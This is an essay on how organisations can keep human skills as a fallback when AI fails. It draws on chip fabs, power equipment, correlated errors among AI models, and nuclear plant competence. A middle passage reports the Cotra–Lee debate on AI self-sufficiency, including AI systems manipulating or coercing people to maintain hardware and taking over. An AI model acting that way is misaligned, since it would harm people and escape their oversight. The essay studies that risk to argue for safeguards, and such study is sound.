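Most AI outages are short, and people can often wait for them to end. The outages at three AI companies on 3 September 2026, for example, lasted two to three hours. In most offices, training staff for years to save one afternoon's work would be a waste of money. Even the suspension of Fable 5, which lasted nearly three weeks, was bearable for people who could use an older model. A town with a day's water in its tanks could have kept its taps running through most of the Iberian blackout, as long as its treatment plant restarted promptly afterwards.

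For AI-only outages this is a good reply, and it removes the case for a human fallback in many jobs. It works less well for jobs that can be interrupted for only a few minutes, as ambulance dispatch might be. It also assumes that people can tell roughly how long they will have to wait. Engineers can often estimate how long a repair will take, but not when a government will lift an order. Waiting also doesn't work for a silent error, because nobody knows it has happened.

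Waiting also depends on somebody else ending the outage. Tens of millions of people in Spain and Portugal could wait because a much smaller number knew how to start a hydroelectric plant, balance supply and demand on an isolated part of the grid, and switch a substation by hand. Being able to wait therefore reduces the number of people who need such skills, but not to zero. The engineers who restore an AI service are among those who can't wait, and their job will be harder if they normally rely on that AI to find faults.

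## Keeping chips, power equipment and data centers running

The engineers who bring an AI service back online depend on other people to keep its hardware working. AI models run on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. Servers can overheat within minutes of losing their cooling. A halt in chipmaking would take longer to affect AI companies, because existing chips would keep running while replacements ran out over months and years.

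### Chips and the machines that print them

A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print patterns on silicon discs, a process called lithography. Turning a disc into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, a Dutch equipment maker. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines.

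The people who run the most advanced fabs are also concentrated in one place, Taiwan, which has over 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, has more than 83,000 employees, and 87 percent of them work on the island, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*.

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial version. ASML's engineers work inside customers' fabs to keep the machines running. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the working day of one such engineer in Arizona. When a machine stops, first-line engineers work on it in the fab while he studies its data remotely and coordinates them. If they can't fix it, specialists in particular modules step in. Local staff solve about 95 percent of problems and call on ASML's regional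 network for the rest.

Training an engineer to do simple maintenance on ASML's machines takes three to six months, and complex repairs can take longer to learn, as Max Cherney of Reuters reported in November 2025. Replacing a part takes much less skill than rebuilding the machine. ASML has nine training centers and expects the new one in Phoenix to train more than 1,000 engineers a year (ASML, 2025). An ASML vice president told Cherney that people who serviced fighter jets in the military are often ideal recruits, so more people could learn this work than now do it. The machines are harder to replace than the engineers, because the most advanced ones cost about $400 million each and ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of only 48 EUV systems in 2025.

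ASML has already had to recover knowledge of its own products. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, which date from the early 1990s, are still in use, and the company wants to keep them running until at least 2035. But experienced engineers are retiring and taking their knowledge with them, so ASML is recovering old documents, reverse engineering and redesigning critical electronics. The cause was retirement rather than automation, but the case shows that a company can lose knowledge of a machine it has never stopped supporting.

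### Moving know-how to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix is a good test of how long it takes to transfer such skills when the experts help. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020. It sent early American recruits to the Taiwanese city of Tainan for 12 to 18 months of training, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*. In 2022 Taiwanese engineers and technicians began travelling to Phoenix to help install and calibrate thousands of pieces of equipment. *Taipei of the Desert* (Rutherford, 2026) puts the first wave at roughly 500 people.

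In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that mass production in Arizona would slip from late 2024 to 2025 because the site lacked workers with the expertise to install equipment. A construction union disputed this and called the company's claims "offensive", Taipei Times (2023) reported. The first fab reached volume production in late 2024, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that its yield, the share of chips that work, was by then higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

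Many of the people behind that result had come from Taiwan. In May 2025, according to Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025), a little under half of the plant's 3,000 employees were Taiwanese, and most of those were there temporarily to train others. By September 2026 the Taiwanese share had fallen to about 40 percent, but the workforce had grown to roughly 3,500, so the number of Taiwanese employees had hardly changed. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) relays a report that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings that May, though TSMC may try to extend some of them.

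TSMC also has to retrain its Arizona engineers for each new generation of chips. Sohail's *TSMC Arizona is sending engineers to Taiwan* reports that in December 2025 the company was again sending engineers there, this time to learn the next two production processes. Entry-level work is quicker to teach. Associated Press' *Community Colleges Rush to Expand Semiconductor Training* (2026) describes a 12-week course for technicians at an Arizona college, in a field where courses once took up to two years.

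TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production. Much of that was construction, so the figure overstates how long it takes to learn the work. But the trainees learned from people at their own company and could train in fabs that were already running. A country that had lost contact with Taiwan would have neither advantage. As long as Arizona's engineers must go to Taiwan to learn each new process, their plant is only partly independent.

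### Waiting for a transformer

Large power transformers raise and lower voltage between power plants, transmission lines and big customers such as data centers. A generator step-up transformer raises a power plant's output to the voltage of the transmission grid. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie tracks how long buyers wait for delivery. The table's figures come from its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and *Mind the gap*, and from its data as quoted in Power Magazine and ColoradoBiz.

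| Period | Equipment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers overall | about 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers overall | 120 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers | 143 or 144 weeks |
| First quarter of 2026 | Generator step-up transformers | over 160 weeks |

PwC analysts estimate that buyers wait up to four years for high-capacity transformers, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). Demand for step-up transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and raw materials ran short. Factories can't expand quickly, partly because they design most large transformers to order and rely on skilled workers to wind the coils. AI is also adding to demand. Wood Mackenzie thinks data centers could account for 40 percent of the electrical equipment market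 if they grow quickly, up from just under 2 percent in 2020.

These waits are for new orders. An owner whose transformer fails might borrow a spare or buy another customer's place in the queue, but otherwise could wait 160 weeks, which is more than three years. Good technicians can catch some faults early enough to repair them, and it takes specialists to move and connect a unit that may weigh hundreds of tons. But once a transformer is beyond repair, having a spare on site matters more than having more trained people.

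### Cooling, networks and servers

The skills needed inside a data center are much more common. Mechanics who repair chillers and pumps do similar work in hospitals and food warehouses, and technicians who splice optical fiber also work for telephone companies. Most cities have several firms that could help. But cooling failures leave so little time that backup equipment has to start automatically or someone has to be on site already. Seabed cables are harder to repair because only a small fleet of specialized ships can do it.

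Failed servers are the easiest to deal with. A technician can swap one quickly if there is a spare, and a newcomer could probably learn the routine in weeks. Software can also move work from a broken machine to a healthy one. CNCF's *Why autonomous infrastructure is the future* (2025), an advocacy post from a software foundation, promotes systems that diagnose and fix faults automatically. Such software can delay the need for repairs, but it can't replace a burnt-out power supply. When the spares run out, the owner has to wait for the chip factories.

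### When the repairers need AI

ASML's engineers already use AI to predict failures and diagnose faults. Chatbots help them search the company's knowledge base, and ASML is developing AI agents to trace the causes of problems. This could create a circular dependence, because AI runs on equipment that technicians repair. If they can't find a fault without AI, a long failure can shut down the AI they need to fix it.

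ASML has not reached that point. It reports that newer and more complex machines such as EUV "still rely heavily on human expertise", and that engineers check the AI's output against physical rules. A broken lithography machine in Arizona also does not shut down the chatbot's data center. The danger is greater with power, cooling and networks, because a fault there can disable the AI at once.

Whether such a failure ends depends on how fast crews can work without AI. Suppose a region has six new faults a day, and its crews can repair ten a day with AI but only four without it. Normally they keep up, and nobody notices how much they rely on the AI. If a storm disables it, the backlog grows by two faults a day. Crews could first repair the faults that are keeping the AI down, but only if they can identify them. If they could repair seven faults a day unaided, the backlog would shrink even while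 the AI was down. These figures are invented, but they suggest that crews can be slower without AI as long as they still repair equipment faster than it breaks.

Offline manuals would help break the circular dependency if somebody keeps them up to date, though ASML's trouble with the PAS 5500 suggests that this is harder than it sounds. A small local AI model with its own power supply would also help, but it might be wrong about unusual faults. Spare parts let crews make repairs without waiting for a factory. They can also make diagnosis easier, because a crew that can't find the fault inside a module can replace the whole thing.

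Crews would also need practice without assistance. ASML's Phoenix center has real machine modules for hands-on training, so instructors there could switch off the diagnostic software for part of a course and time the repairs to measure how fast engineers work unaided.

### How long AI will need people

As long as AI needs people for this maintenance, they have some leverage over it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organization METR, proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone for the end of that dependence. It would consist of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

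In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate that forecast. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra believes manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful yet, and she suspects the AI controlling them is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that must go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Even with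 a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more cheap, durable robots.

Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that if they don't, a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

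TSMC moved its know-how to its Arizona plant largely by moving people, often for a year or more, which suggests that written instructions were not enough. But the plant matched Taiwanese yields with a workforce that was about half new to the company, so outsiders can learn the work in a few years. Companies also have a strong incentive to automate the work, since an industry official told the Associated Press that the United States could be short as many as 157,000 chip workers by 2030.

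Lee's best argument is that companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a task with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. A mine in Chile would still need somebody on site, and such jobs would employ a great many people across the economy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. She also thinks that very intelligent AI might bypass robots altogether by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. The record of delivery robots has little bearing on that possibility.

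Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the work and track how that number shrinks. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too, so human maintenance offers some protection against extinction. It offers less protection against a takeover, because AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work. Once the work took only a few thousand or a few hundred people, captives or willing defectors could do it. Cotra therefore argues for putting safeguards in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

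Lee forecasts that people will remain essential for decades. He can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this arrangement would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts that they would put up with it.

If AI directs the work but still needs people to do it by hand, human leverage would depend on skill as well as numbers. An engineer who understands an EUV lithography machine is hard to replace if they refuse to repair it, but if a worker who only follows instructions refuses, the AI can instruct another willing person. Deskilling could therefore weaken human leverage long before robots can do the manual work.

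Even skilled workers would find this leverage hard to use. If every lithography engineer stopped work, the chips already in data centers would keep running. Data-center technicians could stop AI much faster, but they would also cut off everyone who depends on it.

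## Other AI systems as the backup, instead of people

People may have to maintain AI's hardware for years or decades, but that doesn't mean they must be the backup for everything AI does. A company that depends on one AI model can sign up with two or three rival suppliers and switch when its usual one fails. An extra subscription usually costs much less than keeping staff in practice at work they rarely do, and a model doesn't lose skill when it isn't used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that most application developers already keep another provider's model ready to take over, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up 80 percent of the market.

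AI systems can back each other up only to the extent that they fail independently. They must go down at different times to protect against outages, and make different mistakes to protect against silent errors. Software engineers tested whether separate programs make different mistakes long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program. A computer runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together on one input in a million.

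*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 tests, because a common set could have screened out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

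Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer handled only one of the two angles. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this overlap, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

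Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students argued that the programmers had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of those former students had since tested 20 other programs and also found that their failures were not independent.

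Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single version failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing also can't show that two programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. Engineers read the American standard for critical aircraft systems as allowing at most one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Nobody can run two programs long enough to find out whether they share a fault that rare.

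### The experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, language models with tools for writing and testing software. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115.

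Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same for some triangles, so a short test can miss the mistake.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Two better programs can usually outvote a program like that. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs. 27 programs never failed, including every admitted program from OpenAI's Codex. A buyer who had known which tool to trust would have had fewer failures with one program than with an average group of three.

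Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was only 24 percent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Programs also shared more failures on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, so voting may help least with the cases that ordinary testing is likely to miss.

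### How alike are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

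Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models sometimes give the same one. How often this happens depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In four pairs tested on difficult science questions, the rate ranged from 2 percent to 47 percent.

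Accuracy complicates the comparison, because two models that are nearly always right will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, they would agree on about 65 percent of the questions, with both right on 64 percent and both making the same mistake on about 1 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is about 0.4, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

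Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct.

Similarity limits how much protection a customer can buy by adding models. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models are worth roughly this many independent ones:

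k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they were independent. Adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent ones, which is 1 ÷ r, where r is the average correlation. The table applies that limit to other results, from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The tasks and statistics differ, so the comparison is rough.

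| Source | Whose errors | Average correlation | Most independent votes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine AI judges | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Leading models from different companies, as judges | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Small models making rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
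| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Earlier research that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites | Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 10 |

Human forecasters also share errors, but much less. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that when organizations hand decisions to a few similar models, the same mistakes appear everywhere, replacing the varied mistakes that many people would make.

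### What happens as models improve

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a related result from simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. If this holds generally, a customer who buys the best model from each of three companies gets less diversity than they might expect from three suppliers.

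But the evidence is mixed. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models failed in ways more distinct from other models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models on 62 tasks and finds a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while several other models averaged 0.90 with each other. In the forecasting study, versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Two models can therefore look independent on one kind of work and strongly correlated on another, so a company would have to measure the correlation on its own tasks.

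Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend on multiple-choice tests. If the official answer is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and be scored as making the same mistake. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the items as possible key errors, but these explained little of the correlation.

Better models can also share a larger part of their mistakes and still be safer as a pair. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and share a fifth of their mistakes. They make the same mistake in 4 percent of cases. Two better models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time and share half of their mistakes make the same mistake in only 2.5 percent of cases. The better pair makes fewer mistakes, but checking one model's answers against the other's exposes only half of them, compared with four-fifths for the weak pair.

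### When two services go down together

The same reasoning applies to outages. Suppose two AI services are each down 1 percent of the time, which is about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 0.9 hours.

Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Those causes stop both services for 0.1 percent of the year, or 8.8 hours. The rest of their downtime overlaps by chance for another 0.7 hours, for a total of about 9.5 hours. Adding a third service exposed to the same causes would reduce this only to 8.8 hours. Keeping two services and halving the downtime from shared causes would reduce it to about 5.2 hours. A customer should therefore find out what its suppliers have in common before it pays for a third.

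They may have a good deal in common:

- Training data and methods: developers use much of the same public text and adopt each other's techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately built models may come to process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities.
- Chips: a long halt in Taiwan's production would eventually leave every large provider short.
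- Cloud providers: according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the infrastructure behind the models is even more concentrated than the supply of models. Britain has a regime for supervising outside suppliers that its financial system depends on, and the paper expects it to cover major AI and cloud companies.
- Law: the American order of June 2026 stopped two models from one company, but a rule covering all advanced models would stop a customer's main system and its backup together.
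- Attackers: a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on another, and an attacker who knows which backup a customer uses can prepare for both.

The customer can also introduce a fault that affects every system at once. If a broken sensor reports that river water is clean, three models from three companies may all recommend the wrong dose of chemicals.

### Running a model on the premises

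An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. If customers run a copy on their own computers, no supplier can withdraw it remotely or raise its price, and it keeps working when the internet is down. It still needs electricity, spare parts and somebody who knows how to run it. It may also make the same mistakes as closed models, since their training data and methods overlap.

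The best open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones, but the size of the gap depends on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that leading closed models judged more accurately than open-weight ones on one standard test, but that most of the advantage disappeared on a safety test. In programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the open-weight models GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with about 80 percent of their admitted programs fully correct. The closed models tested were smaller or older ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini, so this doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up.

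A fallback doesn't have to match the system it replaces. If a company did its work well enough with last year's best model, an equally capable open-weight model will do in an emergency. Open-weight models' lag behind the newest models matters more if the company has since reorganized its work around tasks only newer models can do.

A weaker model may even be the better checker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading and open-weight judges, compared with 0.42 between those of leading models from different companies. An open-weight model will raise more false alarms, but it may catch mistakes that the leading models share.

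A company would have to test the local model before relying on it. The computers must handle enough requests, and the company's other software must work with the model's answers. Sending the model a day's real work every few months would test both. It would also give practice to the staff who look after the model, since this fallback still depends on a small amount of human skill.

### When another AI is enough

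Other AI systems are a good fallback when one supplier fails and the rest keep running, as in many AI-only outages, or when a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model. A firm that uses AI to draft letters or sort invoices probably needs no backup beyond a tested alternative supplier and a local model.

Backup AI systems can also catch errors if there is something safe to do when the systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two software systems from the 1980s that worked this way. In Swedish railway signaling, two programs controlled the lights, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps, and a large enough disagreement disconnected the system, but the aircraft could still land safely using backup procedures. Neither design needed a way to determine which program was right. Where stopping is itself dangerous, someone or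 something has to decide between conflicting answers.

Extra models help much less in a general outage of power or networks, and they can't expose a mistake that they all make. Gan and Gan suggest naming a specific error that an organization must detect, then asking what independent evidence would remain if the usual check were lost. Another AI passes this test if it works from different data and has been shown to make different mistakes, which rules out a rival company's model that reads the same faulty sensor.

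People aren't automatically an independent check either. The programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes as each other, and someone who learned a trade from an AI may have picked up its errors. Someone who only reads the backup model's report adds no new evidence, but a laboratory worker who takes a sample from the river and tests it does.

An independent judgment of AI in general is the hardest thing to get from other AI systems, especially when they are judging research on AI. Suppose a government asks five models from five companies whether all leading models have a common flaw, or whether society has come to depend on them too much. If all five answered no, there might be no problem, or the models might share the flaw and be unable to detect it. Asking a sixth model would not settle the matter. AI systems can still propose tests and find evidence, but somebody must be able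 to check that evidence without relying on another model's opinion.

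## Nuclear power plants: from operating a system to redesigning it

How much people must know to take over from a machine or judge its work depends on what has gone wrong. Nuclear regulators have had to be unusually precise about this because the company that runs a reactor often did not design it and hires contractors for much of the specialist work.

"Keeping a skill" can mean anything from being able to run a machine to being able to change its design. A level of competence describes how deep a retained skill goes, and the table lists five.

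| Level | What people can do | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Run the system, by hand if necessary, and bring it to a safe state | Shut the reactor down when a pump fails |
| Diagnose | Find out why the system is misbehaving | Tell whether a falling pressure reading means a leak or a broken gauge |
| Repair | Return the system to the condition its designers specified | Replace a leaking valve and test the new one |
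| Rebuild | Produce the system again from an existing design | Build a second reactor from the same drawings |
| Redesign | Change the design, or work out whether it still does its job in new conditions | Calculate whether control rods can still enter a core with cracked bricks |

A person can be skilled at one of these levels without being skilled at the others, including the lower ones. A good pump designer might be unable to work in a control room, and an operator doesn't need to know how to weld a pipe. Rebuilding a plant requires both drawings and people who can manage hundreds of suppliers. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, cites the new power stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland as projects where decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems.

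### Practice by the shift

An American reactor operator needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), valid only for one plant and the controls named in the license. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. That is 56 or 60 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work. An operator who falls short must work the 40 supervised hours mentioned earlier, which must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. For reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours are enough to return.

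An operator could spend all seven shifts watching a reactor run steadily, which is poor preparation for an emergency. Operators therefore also retrain in cycles of up to two years. They take a comprehensive written exam and must pass an operating test every year. The standard program lists 27 maneuvers and faults, and operators practice those that apply to their plant. Twelve are due every year, including startup, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The other fifteen are due every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can practice on a simulator if it behaves like their plant and has a similar control layout.

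The NRC can approve a different training program in place of the list if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job. Senior operators get credit for directing a maneuver while someone else handles the controls.

Some evidence from aviation supports counting recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), which Gan and Gan cite, tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing and found that recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience did. But Casner and colleagues (2014), also cited there, found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If reactor operators are similar, they will lose some of their ability to diagnose faults before they lose their manual skill at the controls. Drills in which they work out what has failed may then matter more than hours spent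 in the control room.

### When operating skill is enough

If the automatic system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generators breaks down, the operators take over by hand. If that doesn't steady the plant, they shut it down. The fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so they must keep cooling it, and loss of shutdown cooling is another of the 27 drills. Once the cooling is stable, they can wait for engineers who understand the broken system, so the operators don't need to be able to design a new one themselves.

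Operating skill is enough here because the designers foresaw this kind of fault, the plant has a safe state, and the operators can hold it there until help arrives. Some functions run by AI would meet the same conditions. For example, if an AI system that reroutes trains around delays fails, controllers might stop the trains and run a simple fixed timetable until the supplier fixes the software. They would need regular practice with the fixed timetable, but not expertise in machine learning.

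### Knowing enough to challenge a contractor

In Britain, the company that holds the license for a nuclear site is responsible for its safety and can't hand that responsibility to a contractor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore expects the company to be an "intelligent customer". It must know when it needs outside work, specify and set standards for that work, supervise it, and judge the result before accepting it.

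Suppose the company hires a firm to write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. The company's engineers must be able to tell whether the firm has used a suitable method, the right data and the right assumptions. They must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it where necessary, and take the lead in presenting the argument. But they don't have to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves.

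ONR also wants the company to know where it depends on a single person or a specialized contractor, and to plan for losing them. Contractors' staff can count as in-house if they train and work under the company's arrangements, although ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure option.

A company that runs a nuclear plant must also understand the plant's design. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) describes a "design authority", the part of the company that maintains this knowledge throughout the plant's life. It is independent of the people who run the plant and reports to the board. It can reject proposed design changes and can recommend that operators stop if it thinks they are running the plant unsafely. Its staff should know why the design is as it is, what research supports it and what its designers assumed.

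They should also be able to reproduce the design calculations. ONR accepts that a company will normally do this through a close contract with a "responsible designer", an outside firm that keeps the detailed knowledge. The company needs a plan in case that firm goes bankrupt or merges with another. So a British operator must be able to commission a redesign of its reactor and tell whether the result is sound, but it doesn't have to be able to do the redesign alone.

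### British Energy's missing baseline

In 1996 the British government privatized eight nuclear power stations. The new owner, British Energy, ran them through an English and a Scottish subsidiary, and both cut staff. In 1999 ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, audited both subsidiaries to check whether the cuts had gone too far. Its inspectors interviewed more than 250 people. The American campaign group NIRS (2000) submitted the audit report to the NRC in a dispute over a plant in New Jersey.

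The English subsidiary had planned on "doing less, with less", but the amount of work did not fall. The subsidiary filled the gaps with contractors, including some people it had just let go, and the remaining staff had to supervise them on top of their own jobs. It had not clearly defined which skills it needed to keep, so it did not know where to stop cutting. It had only one expert left in each of several nuclear specialties.

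The Scottish subsidiary did have a register of qualified people, which the inspectors welcomed, but some specialties on it were covered only by contractors, and at least one had nobody. The company also had no procedure for taking people off the register when they had stopped practicing a skill. In both subsidiaries, managers had weakened the conditions for letting people go. For example, a requirement to have a trained replacement ready could become an open-ended promise to provide training.

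The inspectors told both companies to stop cutting staff until they could show that their forecasts of future work were reliable and that further changes would not harm safety. But they did not think the problems threatened the stations' immediate safety. They found the experienced staff highly competent and saw no sign that anyone was suppressing safety concerns. There had been warning signs, though, including problems with the quality of safety reviews and some technical advice. The audit is therefore evidence that a company can lose deep expertise while its reactors run normally, but not that this loss caused an accident.

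The operator of Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, had the same weakness as British Energy. An audit the year before had found that reorganization had badly weakened the "management and technical base", according to The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*. The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reports that the operator also depended too much on contractors.

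The British Energy inspectors suggested recognizing an intelligent customer by asking whether its staff could do the work themselves if the contractor disappeared, and when they had last done it. This test is stricter than the 2024 guidance, although even in 1999 the inspectors allowed for teams that could specify and lead work they could not do. It also costs more, because staff have to keep doing some of the work that the company could buy elsewhere. But the inspectors thought people could lose important details without hands-on practice, and someone who only reads reports may not notice what is missing from them. Nuclear weapons designers face a harder version of this problem because they can no longer test complete weapons.

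### When the reactor itself changes

Seven of British Energy's eight stations had advanced gas-cooled reactors, whose cores are built from graphite bricks that can crack as they age. At Hunterston B in Scotland, engineers first saw one important type of crack in August 2014, in a brick of a kind known to be vulnerable. ONR records that it appeared in the main population of bricks the following year. In March 2018 an inspection of Reactor 3 found more cracked bricks than the operating limit of 350. The number was still well below 700, which ONR gives as the core's established tolerance. EDF, which by then ran the station, said in its *Hunterston B Update* (2018) that cracks were appearing slightly faster than its model had predicted. It kept the reactor shut while it worked on a new safety case.

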